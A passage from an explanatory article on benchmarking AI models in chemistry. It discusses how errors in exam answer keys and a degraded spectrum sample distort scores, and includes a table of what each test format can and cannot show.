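Phan and colleagues replied with their own audits in a revised version of their paper. Experts disagreed with the answer key on an estimated 15.4% of the public questions and on about 18% of a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. They argue that several reviewers are necessary because sometimes only one knew of the old paper or basic concept that settled the answer. They also point out that some answers come from a contributor's own experiments, which are hard for outsiders to check in the literature.

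The difference in reviewing methods thus explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%, though the samples also differed. Even 18% is high for an answer key. An answer that only its author can confirm may be correct, but it is a poor basis for marking other answers wrong. FutureHouse has released a smaller set of checked questions, and Phan and colleagues announced a version of the exam that they will keep correcting.

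Errors in the answer key matter most for strong models. If 18% of the listed answers were wrong, a perfect chemist would score about 82%, and differences between models near that level would mean little. A score well above 82% would suggest that the model had been exposed to the answer key.

In tests based on measured spectra, a faulty sample can distort the scores. The Alberts set originally had 16 molecules, but one sample had degraded and no longer matched its recorded structure. Espejo Morales and colleagues removed it and adjusted the earlier results. For a solver with ten correct answers, removing the molecule raises the score from 62.5% to 66.7%.

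### Which conclusions each type of test can support

| Type of test | A high score is good evidence that the model can | It leaves open whether the model can |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Recognise the right answer in a list | Produce the answer without the list |
| Short answers, exact match | Produce the full answer | Explain it correctly |
| Tanimoto similarity | Propose related structures | Identify the compound |
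| Top-k accuracy | Put the right structure on a shortlist | Choose it from the shortlist |
| Simulated spectra | Solve clean problems | Cope with impurities, solvents and noise |
| Measured spectra with the starting material | Identify the product of a known reaction | Identify a compound of unknown origin |
| A few compounds, all solved | Succeed on compounds like these | Succeed reliably |
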